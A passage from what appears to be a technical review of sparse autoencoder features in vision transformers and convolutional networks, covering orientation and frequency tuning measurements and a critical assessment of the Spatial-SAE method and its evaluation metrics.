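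Huml and colleagues kept the reconstruction term but changed the penalty. Their penalty multiplies each coefficient by the squared distance between the patch and the atom, so using an atom that looks unlike the patch incurs a larger penalty. This produced more blobs and a more symmetric distribution of phases, closer to the two-peaked distribution in macaques. They compared phase histograms, which don't show whether orientations and bandwidths also match.

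Changing the form of the sparsity penalty changed the tuning of the filters, even on the same photographs. Rehn and Sommer's change is essentially the difference between an L1 penalty and TopK in SAEs. If one SAE has narrower features than another, this may therefore be due to its sparsity method rather than the image model.

Olshausen and Field's atoms are small images, so one can fit a Gabor function to them directly. An SAE's atom is a direction in activation space rather than an image, so to find its tuning, one has to show the model many images and record the feature's responses.

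### Curve detectors in a convolutional network

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, did this for InceptionV1, an older image classifier. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Earlier researchers had found a family of curve-detecting neurons in it, each responding most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, but the family had gaps at some angles.

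Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. To measure tuning, Gorton used synthetic images of curves with a range of orientations and radii, and recorded each feature's response in standard deviations of its activation. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded at angles where no neuron did. The model therefore represented curves at those angles in combinations of neurons.

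A neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-orientation features rose.

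Gorton presents these results as examples and gives no count of the new detectors. The SAE for the curve layer also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches together, even the most specialized feature had only about 80% of its weight on that branch. The first SAE therefore probably missed parts of many features.

### Curve and position features in vision transformers

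Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, looked for the same kinds of feature in transformers. They trained a TopK SAE on the output of each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on image labels, and annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. Colour and line features were common in early layers, and object features became more common in later ones. In a separate blind test, people rated SAE features as more interpretable than single neurons in every layer.

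The annotated features of the label-trained ViT included curve detectors in the second layer. Kim and colleagues tested them with synthetic images in which every patch contained a curve. For each detector, they plotted the highest activation over all patches and images at each angle. Each detector preferred a specific angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle. Kim and colleagues don't report how many detectors there were.

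Taking the maximum can make tuning look more robust than it is. A feature that responds to a 30-degree curve at any position gets the same score at that angle as one that responds only if the curve has a particular radius and sits in a particular part of the patch. This is a concern in early layers. For example, one first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the patch grid, and doesn't fire when the same corner is split across several patches.

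Kim and colleagues also looked for position detectors, using the mutual information between a feature's firing and its position on the grid:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\Big].$$

Here $r_p$ is how often the feature fires at position $p$, $r$ is its overall firing rate, and $T$ is the number of patches. They counted features with a value above 0.05 as position detectors. In early layers, these detectors fire on particular rows, columns or single patches, and in deeper layers they fire on broader areas. This fits the loss of exact position information that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2.

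The two studies' measures can disagree about features that fire rarely. On a 14 by 14 grid, a feature that always fires in the leftmost column and nowhere else has a mutual information of about 0.26 nats. If it fires there in only 10% of images, and still nowhere else, the value drops to about 0.02 nats and the feature no longer counts as a position detector. The footprint entropy that Fel and colleagues use is the same in both cases.

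### How curve features form

To trace how features in one layer produce those in the next, Kim and colleagues built what they call a residual replacement model. It represents the model's activations at each layer as SAE features plus an error term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For a feature $u$ in one layer and $d$ in the next, they estimate the importance of the connection as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

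where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ and $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the score of a class. Starting from the last layer, they keep the most important features at each step back. The result is called a circuit.

When $m$ was the activation of a feature for the upper half of curves, the circuit began with colour-contrast features in the first layer. These fed into a line detector, which fed into a simpler curve detector in the third layer and then into the target feature in the fourth. InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons in a similar order, despite its very different architecture. In another circuit, sharp position detectors combined into broader ones, which helped a later feature detect the left side of objects.

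Averaged over circuit sizes, feature circuits recovered 94.1% of the class score in the label-trained ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, while circuits of single neurons recovered 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%. These figures are for class predictions, though, and the curve circuit is an individual example. The position circuit also includes an error term, so part of its computation doesn't go through any SAE feature.

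### Filtering tests on deep features

Synthetic curves and lines are suitable for testing features in early layers, but a deep feature for rabbits may not respond to them at all. Such a feature can instead be tested by starting with photographs that activate it and removing part of their content.

Fel and colleagues tested how image filters change the activations of DINOv2 features that matter for depth estimation. They used a median blur to suppress shadows, a smoothing filter that preserves object edges, and a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes gradual changes. The features formed three main groups according to how their activations changed. One group responded to perspective, such as converging lines, another to soft changes in lighting, and the third to abrupt changes in the amount of detail, such as the border between a sharp foreground and a blurred background. Some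 features had mixed responses and didn't fit neatly into any group.

The test shows that deep features differ in the kind of image content they need, but it doesn't give their preferred frequencies, because median and edge-preserving filters have no fixed cutoff. What these filters remove depends on the surrounding pixels. Tests with uniform gratings can also miss features in the third group. For example, a feature that detects a change from fine to coarse texture may stay off for a uniform grating of any frequency, even though it depends heavily on frequency.

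### Orientation tuning with gratings

*IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tuning measurements for SAE features. It covers several families of vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3, OpenCLIP and MAE (a model trained to fill in missing patches), at nine depths in each model. The stimuli were 720 images of gratings that fade out towards the edges, one for every combination of 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies.

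At each depth they trained a ReLU SAE with 2,048 features on 256 natural photographs, which they rotated at random so that no orientation was more common than another. This SAE is far smaller than the one Fel and colleagues trained, and it saw far fewer images. They then measured each feature's tuning as follows:

1. Show a grating and average the feature's activation over all patch tokens.
2. Combine the four phases by taking the root mean square, so that the exact position of the stripes matters less.
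3. For each frequency, compute the orientation selectivity index (OSI), and keep the frequency where it is highest.
4. Shuffle the orientation labels many times and repeat the calculation. The feature counts as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores match or exceed the real one.
5. Fit a smooth peak to the tuning curve of each selective feature and measure its half-width at half its height.

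The index treats each orientation as an arrow on a circle and measures how far the arrows agree:

$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\big|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\big|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)},$$

where $\tilde r(\theta_k)$ is the response at orientation $\theta_k$ minus the feature's lowest response. The angle is doubled because a grating looks the same after a turn of 180 degrees. A feature that responds at only one orientation scores 1.

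Selective features were most common in early layers. MAE kept the most of them in deep layers, while AIMv2, a model trained to predict the next patch, lost them earliest. Tuning half-widths were typically between 15 and 40 degrees, which Mohan and colleagues describe as similar to V1. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but their tuning was broader.

These results show that SAE features of vision transformers can have clear orientation tuning, but the scoring method affects which features count as tuned. It subtracts the lowest response, which removes any constant activation. A feature that activates at 10.0 for 35 orientations and 10.1 for the last one therefore scores a perfect 1, although orientation hardly affects it. Mohan and colleagues subtract the minimum because raw activations can be negative. ReLU features are never negative, so one could skip this step for them.

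The shuffling test also rejects the sharpest features. If a feature responds at only one of the 36 orientations, every shuffled curve also has a single peak and scores 1, so the feature can never count as selective. A feature that responds equally at two neighbouring orientations fails too, since two random orientations are neighbours about 5.7% of the time. So the method can't find features with tuning much narrower than about 10 degrees. Comparing each feature's tuning across two separate sets of gratings would avoid this problem.

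Features that never respond to gratings may also be common. With 2,048 features and a 5% threshold, about 100 should pass a selectivity test by chance, but Mohan and colleagues found fewer than 20 selective features in some layers. Most features in those layers probably responded too little to be tested.

The model retains information about orientation in deeper layers, even though it loses selective features there. A linear probe on the average patch activation predicted a grating's orientation with an $R^2$ above 95% at every depth. The probe's targets were $\sin 2\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, which put horizontal and vertical at opposite ends of an axis. Fel and colleagues found a similar arrangement in DINOv2, where an atom for vertical lines and an atom for horizontal lines point in almost opposite directions.

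### How much frequency information do the layers contain?

Mohan and colleagues leave spatial frequency to future work. They do vary it, but for each feature they choose the frequency at which it is most selective for orientation, which may not be the frequency that activates it most.

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) studied frequency directly, but in whole layers and without an SAE. They converted 10,000 photographs to greyscale and used a Fourier transform to measure how much of each image's energy fell into each of 12 frequency bands. They then trained linear probes to predict these amounts from the activations of CLIP and DINOv2. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true energy on ImageNet, averaged over the bands.

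| Model | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2-base | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Frequency content was easiest to read from the middle layers. In DINOv2, the correlation fell again from the average of the last layer's patch tokens to the class token, which serves as the output. An SAE trained on the class token may therefore capture less frequency information than one trained on patch tokens.

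Averaging over patches is a simpler explanation for the low scores at the first stage than the one Kitessa and Zhao give, that the patch embedding acts as a low-pass filter. The embedding is a linear function of the pixels, so averaging it over all patches gives the probe only a transformed version of the average patch. Energy depends on the squares of the pixel values' Fourier components, which a linear probe can't compute from an average. The individual patch tokens could still contain plenty of fine detail. In CLIP, the first stage also uses averaged patches while the middle layer uses the class token, so comparing them changes both the layer and the type of input to the probe.

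The middle-layer scores were high in every band. For an image 224 pixels wide, about seven of the 12 bands lie above 8 cycles per image, the limit for a row of 16 patches. The models therefore seem to keep information about detail inside the patches. This isn't conclusive, because a probe can partly predict the frequency content of a photograph from its subject. An image of grass, for example, usually contains a lot of fine detail. A layer could also contain this information even if no single SAE feature is tuned to frequency.

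### How to measure frequency tuning in SAE features

No one appears to have published frequency tuning curves for the SAE features of vision transformers yet. The closest examples come from models of the brain. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied an SAE to a transformer trained on neural recordings and measured responses to moving gratings. The typical SAE feature responded strongly to 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for units in the baseline. The frequencies tested were temporal, between 1 and 8 cycles per second, and did not measure the width of the stripes.

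In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) used static gratings to measure the preferred spatial frequency of internal units in networks that predict activity in mouse V1. The average was 0.126 cycles per pixel. They also measured how each unit's response depended on contrast and phase. These units are not SAE features, but the procedure would be the same for SAE features.

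The protocol from Mohan and colleagues needs only a few changes to measure frequency tuning. Each feature already has a response for every combination of orientation and frequency, so one can take its preferred orientation and plot the response against frequency. The peak gives the preferred frequency, and the half-height points give the bandwidth in octaves. Their five frequencies, about 0.6 octaves apart, are too widely spaced for this, because a one-octave filter would have only one or two points above half height. Sampling three frequencies per octave from 1 to 64 cycles per image would require 19 frequencies and 2,736 images, which is still a small experiment.

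The main change is to the upper frequency limit, which Mohan and colleagues set to avoid aliasing, where a fine pattern sampled at widely spaced points looks like a coarse one. Their limit is $0.75 \times P/2$ cycles per image, where $P$ is the patch size, which gives 5.25 cycles for 14-pixel patches and 6 for 16-pixel patches. But larger patches form a coarser grid, so the limit should fall as patch size increases. For 32-pixel patches the formula gives 12 cycles, while a row of seven patches can represent only 3.5. They may have meant $P$ to be the number of patches across the image.

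Either way, for 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches the finest grating has at most 6 cycles per image, each at least 37 pixels wide. This excludes nearly all texture. The fur in the earlier example has 56 cycles per image, so these gratings would never test a fur feature at its preferred frequency.

Features can be tested with gratings above 8 cycles per image, the sampling limit of a grid 16 patches wide. A grating with 17 cycles shifts by the same fraction of a cycle from one patch to the next as a grating with one cycle, but the patches look different. Each contains about one full cycle of the 17-cycle grating and only a small part of a cycle of the other. In DINOv2, a patch has 588 pixel values and its token has 768 numbers, so the token has room for this detail. The pixels set the true limit, which is 112 cycles for vertical or horizontal stripes in an image 224 pixels wide.

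Higher frequencies require more care with phase. A vertical grating with exactly 16 cycles across the image looks identical in every patch of a 16 by 16 grid. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 when a stripe falls in a certain quarter of the cycle, and is otherwise off. If the grating is shown at four evenly spaced phases, the average over patches is 1 for one phase and 0 for the others, so the root mean square over phases is 0.5. If the grating is tilted so that different patches contain different phases, the average is about 0.25 at every phase, and so is the root mean square. The feature then seems to prefer vertical stripes, although it responds equally well to both gratings. Taking the root mean square over phases at each patch, and then averaging over patches, gives 0.5 in both cases.

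Patch size also limits how sharp the tuning can be. A 14-pixel patch contains less than one full cycle of any grating below 16 cycles per image. By the same reasoning as for Gabor filters, a feature that uses pixels from only one patch could have a one-octave bandwidth only at frequencies above roughly 29 cycles per image. Narrow tuning at lower frequencies would require information from several patches, so it should appear only after attention has mixed the tokens.

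In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop to zero because other features respond more strongly to the same grating, which would make its tuning look narrower than it is. Recording the encoder's scores before the TopK step would separate this effect from the feature's own tuning.

For deep features that don't respond to gratings, the better test is to filter photographs that already activate them. The filters should have known cutoffs, unlike those in the depth experiment. One could remove one octave at a time and plot how much the activation falls. The fur feature should lose most of its activation when the band around 56 cycles is removed, while a feature for the dog's outline should depend more on lower frequencies. Replacing each removed band with one from another photograph, rather than leaving it empty, would help keep the images closer to those the model was trained on.

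## Why do features cover objects in fragments, and does a spatial prior fix it?

Image frequency describes the pixels that drive a feature, but the feature's activation map also varies across the grid, often more than its subject seems to require. A feature for grass may fire on most of a lawn but leave holes that other features fill. Mencattini and colleagues show such fragments in DINOv2 for features that match grass, ceilings, staircases and paintings. They attribute the fragments to an implicit assumption in the SAE's loss and propose a replacement called Spatial-SAE.

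### Why the ordinary loss ignores layout

Let the rows of $H$ be the activations of one image's $p$ patches, the rows of $Z$ their codes, and the rows of $D$ the atoms. The ordinary loss for the image is

$$\mathcal{L}(Z, D; H) = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big[\lVert h_i - z_i D\rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z_i)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Each term involves a single patch. Now shuffle the patches with a permutation matrix $P$. The encoder handles each row separately, so every patch takes its code along to its new position, and the codes become $PZ$. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so $\mathcal{L}(PZ, D; PH) = \mathcal{L}(Z, D; H)$. In fact, the ordinary SAEs in the comparison trained on shuffled batches of 4,096 patches.

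The loss can also be read as a statement about probability. Minimizing it gives the most probable codes if the reconstruction errors are Gaussian and the codes have the prior distribution

$$p(Z) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_i R(z_i)\Big) = \prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_i)\big).$$

A prior that is a product over patches treats each patch's features as independent of those in other patches. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) first made this argument about successive tokens in language models, where up to 80% of a token's variance could be predicted from the 500 tokens before it. TopK and BatchTopK replace the sparsity penalty with a selection rule that doesn't use positions either.

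Codes for different patches can be dependent even under an independence prior, because the encoder is a fixed function and usually gives almost the same code to two patches with almost the same activation. But when two codes reconstruct a patch about equally well, the loss doesn't favor the one that gives a more coherent map. In a TopK SAE with 16 active features, the features ranked 16th and 17th on a patch of grass may differ in strength by 1%. A tiny change from one patch to the next can then swap them, which leaves a hole in one map and an isolated dot in the other. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must give some nearby activations different sets of features.

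### Do neighbouring activations depend on each other?

Mencattini and colleagues measured how much of a patch's activation its neighbours explain, then repeated the measurement with the same number of random patches from the same image. The random patches control for whatever the whole image shares, such as its subject and lighting. The neighbours explained more than the random patches did. Nearby patches were also more similar to each other than distant ones in every layer.

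Position codes could account for part of this. When Mencattini and colleagues averaged the activations at each grid position over many images, the averages formed a recognizable grid. *What DINO saw* also describes work in which DINOv2's positional structure persisted across the layers as a two-dimensional sheet. But neighbouring patches were still connected after Fel and colleagues removed the positional information from DINOv2's tokens, so position can't be the whole explanation.

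Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, tested the dependence by changing the surroundings. They ran DINOv2 on full images of 32 by 32 patches and on crops of 20 by 20 patches, keeping the pixels of each shared patch unchanged, and measured how much each shared patch's token changed. In the layer with the largest effect, tokens for background 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32% to 67% more than tokens for background at least 64 pixels away.

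Much of this excess arose because objects tend to sit near the centre of a photograph. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same image position, the excess vanished in the two models without registers and was 8% and 20% in the two models with them. It also faded towards the last layer, which Mencattini and colleagues used. The crop test is therefore good evidence that objects affect nearby tokens in the middle of the network, but weak evidence about the activations that Spatial-SAE was built for. The comparison with random patches is more relevant to those activations.

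### Other possible causes of holes

Neighbouring activations depend on each other, so the independence prior is wrong for images. But sparsity can also cause the holes, so the prior isn't necessarily to blame. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes this effect, called absorption, in language: if one feature detects the name "Lily", a general feature for female names may stop firing on "Lily", because using both would be less sparse. In an image, a dog feature might switch off on the ears because a dog-ear feature fires there. *C²R* (2026) proves for a simplified case that L1 penalties and TopK favour such solutions over clean, separate features when both reconstruct equally well.

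Features may also cover objects in fragments because some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs often cover such a concept with many atoms, each responding to a limited range of values. Their evidence comes from synthetic data and language models, but an image SAE could similarly split a lawn that runs from bright sun into shade.

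Absorption should put the holes in the same place on the object in every image, wherever the more specific feature fires, while near-ties between features should scatter them. Mencattini and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it is unclear how many holes come from the missing spatial preference.

### Measuring how patchy a map is

To measure map frequency, treat the patches as points in a graph and join neighbours $i$ and $j$ by an edge of weight $w_{ij}$. The graph Laplacian is $L = \Delta - W$, where $W$ contains the weights and $\Delta$ is a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each patch. For a map $x$ with one value per patch,

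$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges}} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

For a row of four patches with weights of 1, the Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map 1,1,0,0 changes once along the row, so $x^\top L x = 1$. Dividing by the map's squared length of 2 gives a normalized variation of 0.5. The map 1,0,1,0 changes three times, so its normalized variation is $3/2 = 1.5$. Both maps have two active patches, but the second varies three times as much.

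The eigenvectors of $L$ act like waves on the grid, and their eigenvalues act like frequencies. For this row, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. To score a feature, Mencattini and colleagues first subtract each map's mean. They then sum the variation over many images, divide it by the summed squared length, and divide the result by the largest eigenvalue, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The two example maps score 0.29 and 0.88. Subtracting the mean also gives a map and its inverse the same score, so a feature that fires everywhere except on an object scores the same as one that fires only on the object.

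Map frequency can be high either because a feature covers a large object in fragments or because it covers a small object completely. On a 16 by 16 grid where each patch has up to four neighbours, a complete map of the dog from the earlier example, a solid block of 10 by 8 patches, scores 0.08. A feature that fires on a single interior patch scores 0.51, although its map has no holes either.

### How Spatial-SAE works

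Spatial-SAE splits the code of each patch into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ should represent what a patch shares with its neighbours, such as a wall or a lawn. The local part $r_i$, which Mencattini and colleagues call the innovation, should represent what differs, such as boundaries and small objects. Lubana and colleagues make a similar split for language, dividing each activation into a component that is predictable from the context and one that is new.

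The next step is a prior that ties neighbouring patches together. With $S$ and $R$ holding the two parts for all patches, it is

$$p(S, R) \propto \exp\Big\{-\lambda_S\lVert S\rVert_1 - \lambda_R\lVert R\rVert_1 - \frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\text{edges}} w_{ij}\big(\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert^2\big) + \kappa\lVert R\rVert^2\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first two terms favour sparse codes. The sum over edges makes smooth codes more probable when neighbours agree, and local codes more probable when they differ. The term with $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue of $L$, stops the reward for differences from growing without limit as the local activations grow. The strength $\mu$ controls all the spatial terms, and setting it to zero makes the patches independent again.

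Taking the negative logarithm and adding the reconstruction error gives the loss:

$$\frac12\lVert H - (S+R)D\rVert^2 + \lambda_S\lVert S\rVert_1 + \lambda_R\lVert R\rVert_1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top L S) + \mathrm{Tr}\big(R^\top(\kappa I - L)R\big)\Big].$$

On the row of four patches, the smooth term is 1 for the map 1,1,0,0 and 3 for 1,0,1,0. The local term is instead larger for the first map, at 5.83 compared with 3.83 for the second. Shuffling the patches now changes the loss, unless all neighbours stay adjacent, as they do in a mirror reflection.

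Finally, an encoder has to find the two parts, because the activations come unlabelled. For each patch, it works as follows:

1. Collect the activations of the neighbours. For DINOv2, these are the 12 patches within two steps on the grid.
2. Use the neighbours' average as a query, let an attention layer combine their activations, and keep the strongest features. This is the smooth code, and the patch's own activation plays no part in it.
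3. Decode the smooth code and subtract the result from the patch's activation.
4. Encode what remains to get the local code.
5. Add the two reconstructions together.

Unlike the derivation, the working version uses separate sets of atoms for the two parts and, with TopK, has no L1 terms. Mencattini and colleagues also chose how to divide the atoms and active features between the parts. For TopK, they assigned 2,688 of the 3,072 atoms and 14 of the 16 active features to the smooth part.

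### Tests with known concepts

Nobody knows the true concepts in DINOv2, so Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations. They built on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark in which the true concepts and their activations are known, and arranged the concepts on a 16 by 16 grid. They made smooth concepts by blurring random noise and cutting off the weakest values. Local concepts were small spots that faded with distance from their centres and occupied only alternating squares, like one colour on a chessboard.

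The experiments used 60 settings, which differed in the blur, the size of the smooth areas and the size of the spots. Running each setting with five seeds gave 300 matched comparisons for each sparsity method. The methods included JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for every feature. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE beat an ordinary SAE.

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU | JumpReLU |
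|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms match true concepts (MCC) | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Atoms mix fewer concepts | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 96.0% |
| Features fire in the right places (F1) | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Reconstruction ($R^2$) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These win rates overstate the benefit of the spatial prior. In the synthetic tests, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local activations separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. A two-part model given the same separate activations, but with no spatial penalty, still beat the ordinary SAE on the three concept measures in 98% to 99% of cases across 159 configurations.

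The fair test of the prior compares two-part models with and without the penalty. At the strength used for the table, the penalty improved the three measures in 80% to 85% of configurations. A weaker penalty improved them in 91% to 96%, and a stronger one in 64% to 79%. The best-tuned version gained up to 6.9 percentage points of F1. These comparisons used only TopK and one seed, but they support a real benefit from the prior.

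Mencattini and colleagues stress that they did not draw the data from the prior, since that would have guaranteed good results. This makes the test fairer, but the data still has the two kinds of structure that the method is designed to find. The chessboard spots suit the method especially well because the local penalty favours features that are never active on adjacent patches. There is no reason to expect small objects in real images to skip every other patch.

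### Tests on DINOv2

Both kinds of SAE were trained on the last layer of DINOv2-base with registers, using photographs from ADE20K, where every pixel has a label such as "grass" or "lamp". With TopK and 16 active features, Spatial-SAE reached a normalized F1 of 65.4, compared with 57.5 for the ordinary SAE, and a region coherence of 25.9, compared with 15.5.

Normalized F1 measures how well the best single feature for a class matches the class's segmentation mask. Counting patches,

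$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of patches where the feature fires on the class, $FP$ where it fires elsewhere, and $FN$ where it misses the class. Suppose a lawn covers 100 patches, and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 10 others. Its F1 is $120/170 \approx 0.71$. If a linear probe trained with the labels reaches 0.88, the feature gets $0.71/0.88 \approx 80\%$. The final score averages this ratio over the classes on which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6. For each class it uses only images that contain the class, so a grass feature that also fires on carpets in other photographs loses nothing.

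Region coherence compares the whole codes of pairs of patches. It measures how much more similar the codes are when both patches are in the same labelled region than when they are in different regions, with the distance between patches held equal. If the average similarities were 0.40 and 0.25 at every distance, the score would be 15. Patches on region boundaries don't count, so an object only one or two patches wide may not be counted at all.

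Normalized F1 improved with every sparsity method, and reconstruction got worse. All figures are percentages.

| Sparsity method | $R^2$, ordinary | $R^2$, Spatial-SAE | Normalized F1, ordinary | Normalized F1, Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| BatchTopK | 69.2 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| ReLU | 53.7 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| JumpReLU | 52.2 | 41.4 | 52.1 | 56.7 |

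Mencattini and colleagues call the loss in reconstruction quality modest, which understates it. With TopK, the share of variance that the SAE fails to reproduce rises from about 30% to 48%. They add that the loss is concentrated at high map frequencies, "where concepts do not live". The ordinary SAE's advantage in $R^2$ does grow from 0.11 at the lowest frequencies to 0.37 at the highest, but 0.11 is still a loss in the range that contains large objects and regions.

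Their evidence about which frequencies concepts occupy comes from the same segmentation masks. At the highest frequencies, ordinary codes have more than four times the share of energy that the masks have. But a mask covers a whole dog evenly, with no separate patches for its eyes or outline. Features for these parts would produce extra high-frequency energy even if they worked perfectly, and DINOv2 has many border features.

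### Must better features reconstruct worse?

Mencattini and colleagues expected to lose some reconstruction because of an earlier theory. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an SAE $\theta$ by three quantities. The rate $R(\theta)$ is the average number of active features, and the distortion $D(\theta)$ is the average squared reconstruction error. The polysemanticity $P(\theta)$ measures how far the $m$ atoms $d_i$ are from single true concepts $v_\ell$:

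$$P = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

An atom that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. The tradeoff is then the lowest rate possible within given limits on the other two:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf_\theta\,\{R(\theta) : D(\theta) \le D_0,\ P(\theta) \le P_0\}.$$

Lowering the limit $P_0$ leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, so the lowest possible rate can only stay the same or rise. This holds for any data, but we can't infer from it how large any increase is.

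In a simplified model, a dictionary's error depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose there are three concepts, cow, grass and sky, but only two atoms. One dictionary has an atom for cow and one for sky. Another replaces the cow atom with a mixture of cow and grass. The second dictionary has the lower error if cows appear with grass more often than without it. The model assumes that concepts are perpendicular, every atom is an exact sum of concepts, and there are fewer atoms than concepts.

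So a monosemantic SAE may have to reconstruct worse than a polysemantic one. But worse reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE is monosemantic, since a badly trained SAE also reconstructs worse. The theory is also about the best possible SAEs, and real ones may be able to improve on everything at once, as JumpReLU did in the synthetic tests. The lower $R^2$ on DINOv2 is therefore consistent with better features but isn't evidence for them.

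The theory does give a good reason not to judge an SAE by $R^2$ alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found, on data with known concepts, that better reconstruction did not come with better features.

An ordinary TopK SAE could not make the same trade by using fewer active features, at least in the range Mencattini and colleagues tested. Across six settings, from 8 to 256 active features per patch, its normalized F1 never exceeded 58.0%. But Spatial-SAE's advantage depends on its lower $R^2$. With 256 active features, it had an $R^2$ of 69.1% and a normalized F1 of 57.3%, almost the same as an ordinary SAE with only 16. With ReLU, both kinds of SAE reached an $R^2$ of 66.1%, but the ordinary one had a higher F1, 49.1% against 44.8%, and used a quarter as many features.

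### Do the scores just reward smoothness?

Spatial-SAE's loss makes neighbouring codes agree, and region coherence measures how well codes agree within a region, so a gain in that score is almost guaranteed. The score can rise even when the code becomes nearly useless. When Mencattini and colleagues raised the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.1, coherence rose by a median of 16 points while normalized F1 fell by 43 and $R^2$ by 28. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) guards against a similar collapse in language models with an extra term that pushes the codes of unrelated samples apart.

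Normalized F1 is more trustworthy, since it fell when smoothing went too far, but it is still biased towards filled regions. If the lawn feature from the example fired on 90 patches of grass and 20 other patches, its F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.86, despite twice as many false alarms. The metric also gives no credit to features whose meaning doesn't match their location, such as Elsewhere features or the non-local features that Han and colleagues observed.

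The best evidence against the smoothness objection is a control that applied the smoothing penalty to the whole code, with no local part. At the chosen penalty strength of 0.001, the two-part model had a higher normalized F1 than the control in all 14 matched comparisons, by 6.1 points on average, but its coherence was 2.9 points lower. If the scores depended only on smoothness, the control should have scored higher on both measures.

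At ten times that strength, however, the best smoothing-only model reached a normalized F1 of 66.0%, slightly above the main Spatial-SAE result, with an $R^2$ of 41.9%. The best two-part model reached 71.0% with an $R^2$ of 35.1%. Smoothing alone can therefore match the main gain in F1, but adding the local part achieves that gain with a smaller loss of $R^2$. *CFM* (2026) instead makes CLIP's patch activations more consistent before passing them to an ordinary SAE.

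Mencattini and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can read images, rate features without telling it which SAE they came from. For each class, they gave it the seven images that most activated the best feature, with the activation map drawn on top. It separately scored whether the active regions showed the same concept and how completely and tightly the map covered that concept. Spatial-SAE scored higher on both with every sparsity method.

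The coverage score has the same bias as F1, since it penalizes gaps. The concept score is more independent, because it compares images with one another. It also helps with the carpet problem, since the strongest images can come from anywhere in the held-out set. But part of the gain could arise because a large, solid region is easier to recognize than a few scattered patches. The ratings also cover at most 132 of the 3,072 features in each SAE, all from one seed and chosen because they matched a labelled class.

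Automatic ratings may be unreliable too. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello tested whether several interpretability scores for language-model SAEs change with rate and distortion as the theory predicts. With TopK SAEs, ratings by a language model did worst, ordering 89% of the comparable pairs the wrong way round. Ratings of image features may behave differently, but if they have the same problem, blinding won't fix it, because it removes only the rater's bias towards one method.

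### What happens to small and thin things?

Some concepts are themselves scattered or narrow, such as windows on a facade, eyes or street lamps. The smooth part penalizes their maps, so Spatial-SAE relies on the local part to represent them. The TopK version leaves two active features per patch and 384 atoms for all local detail.

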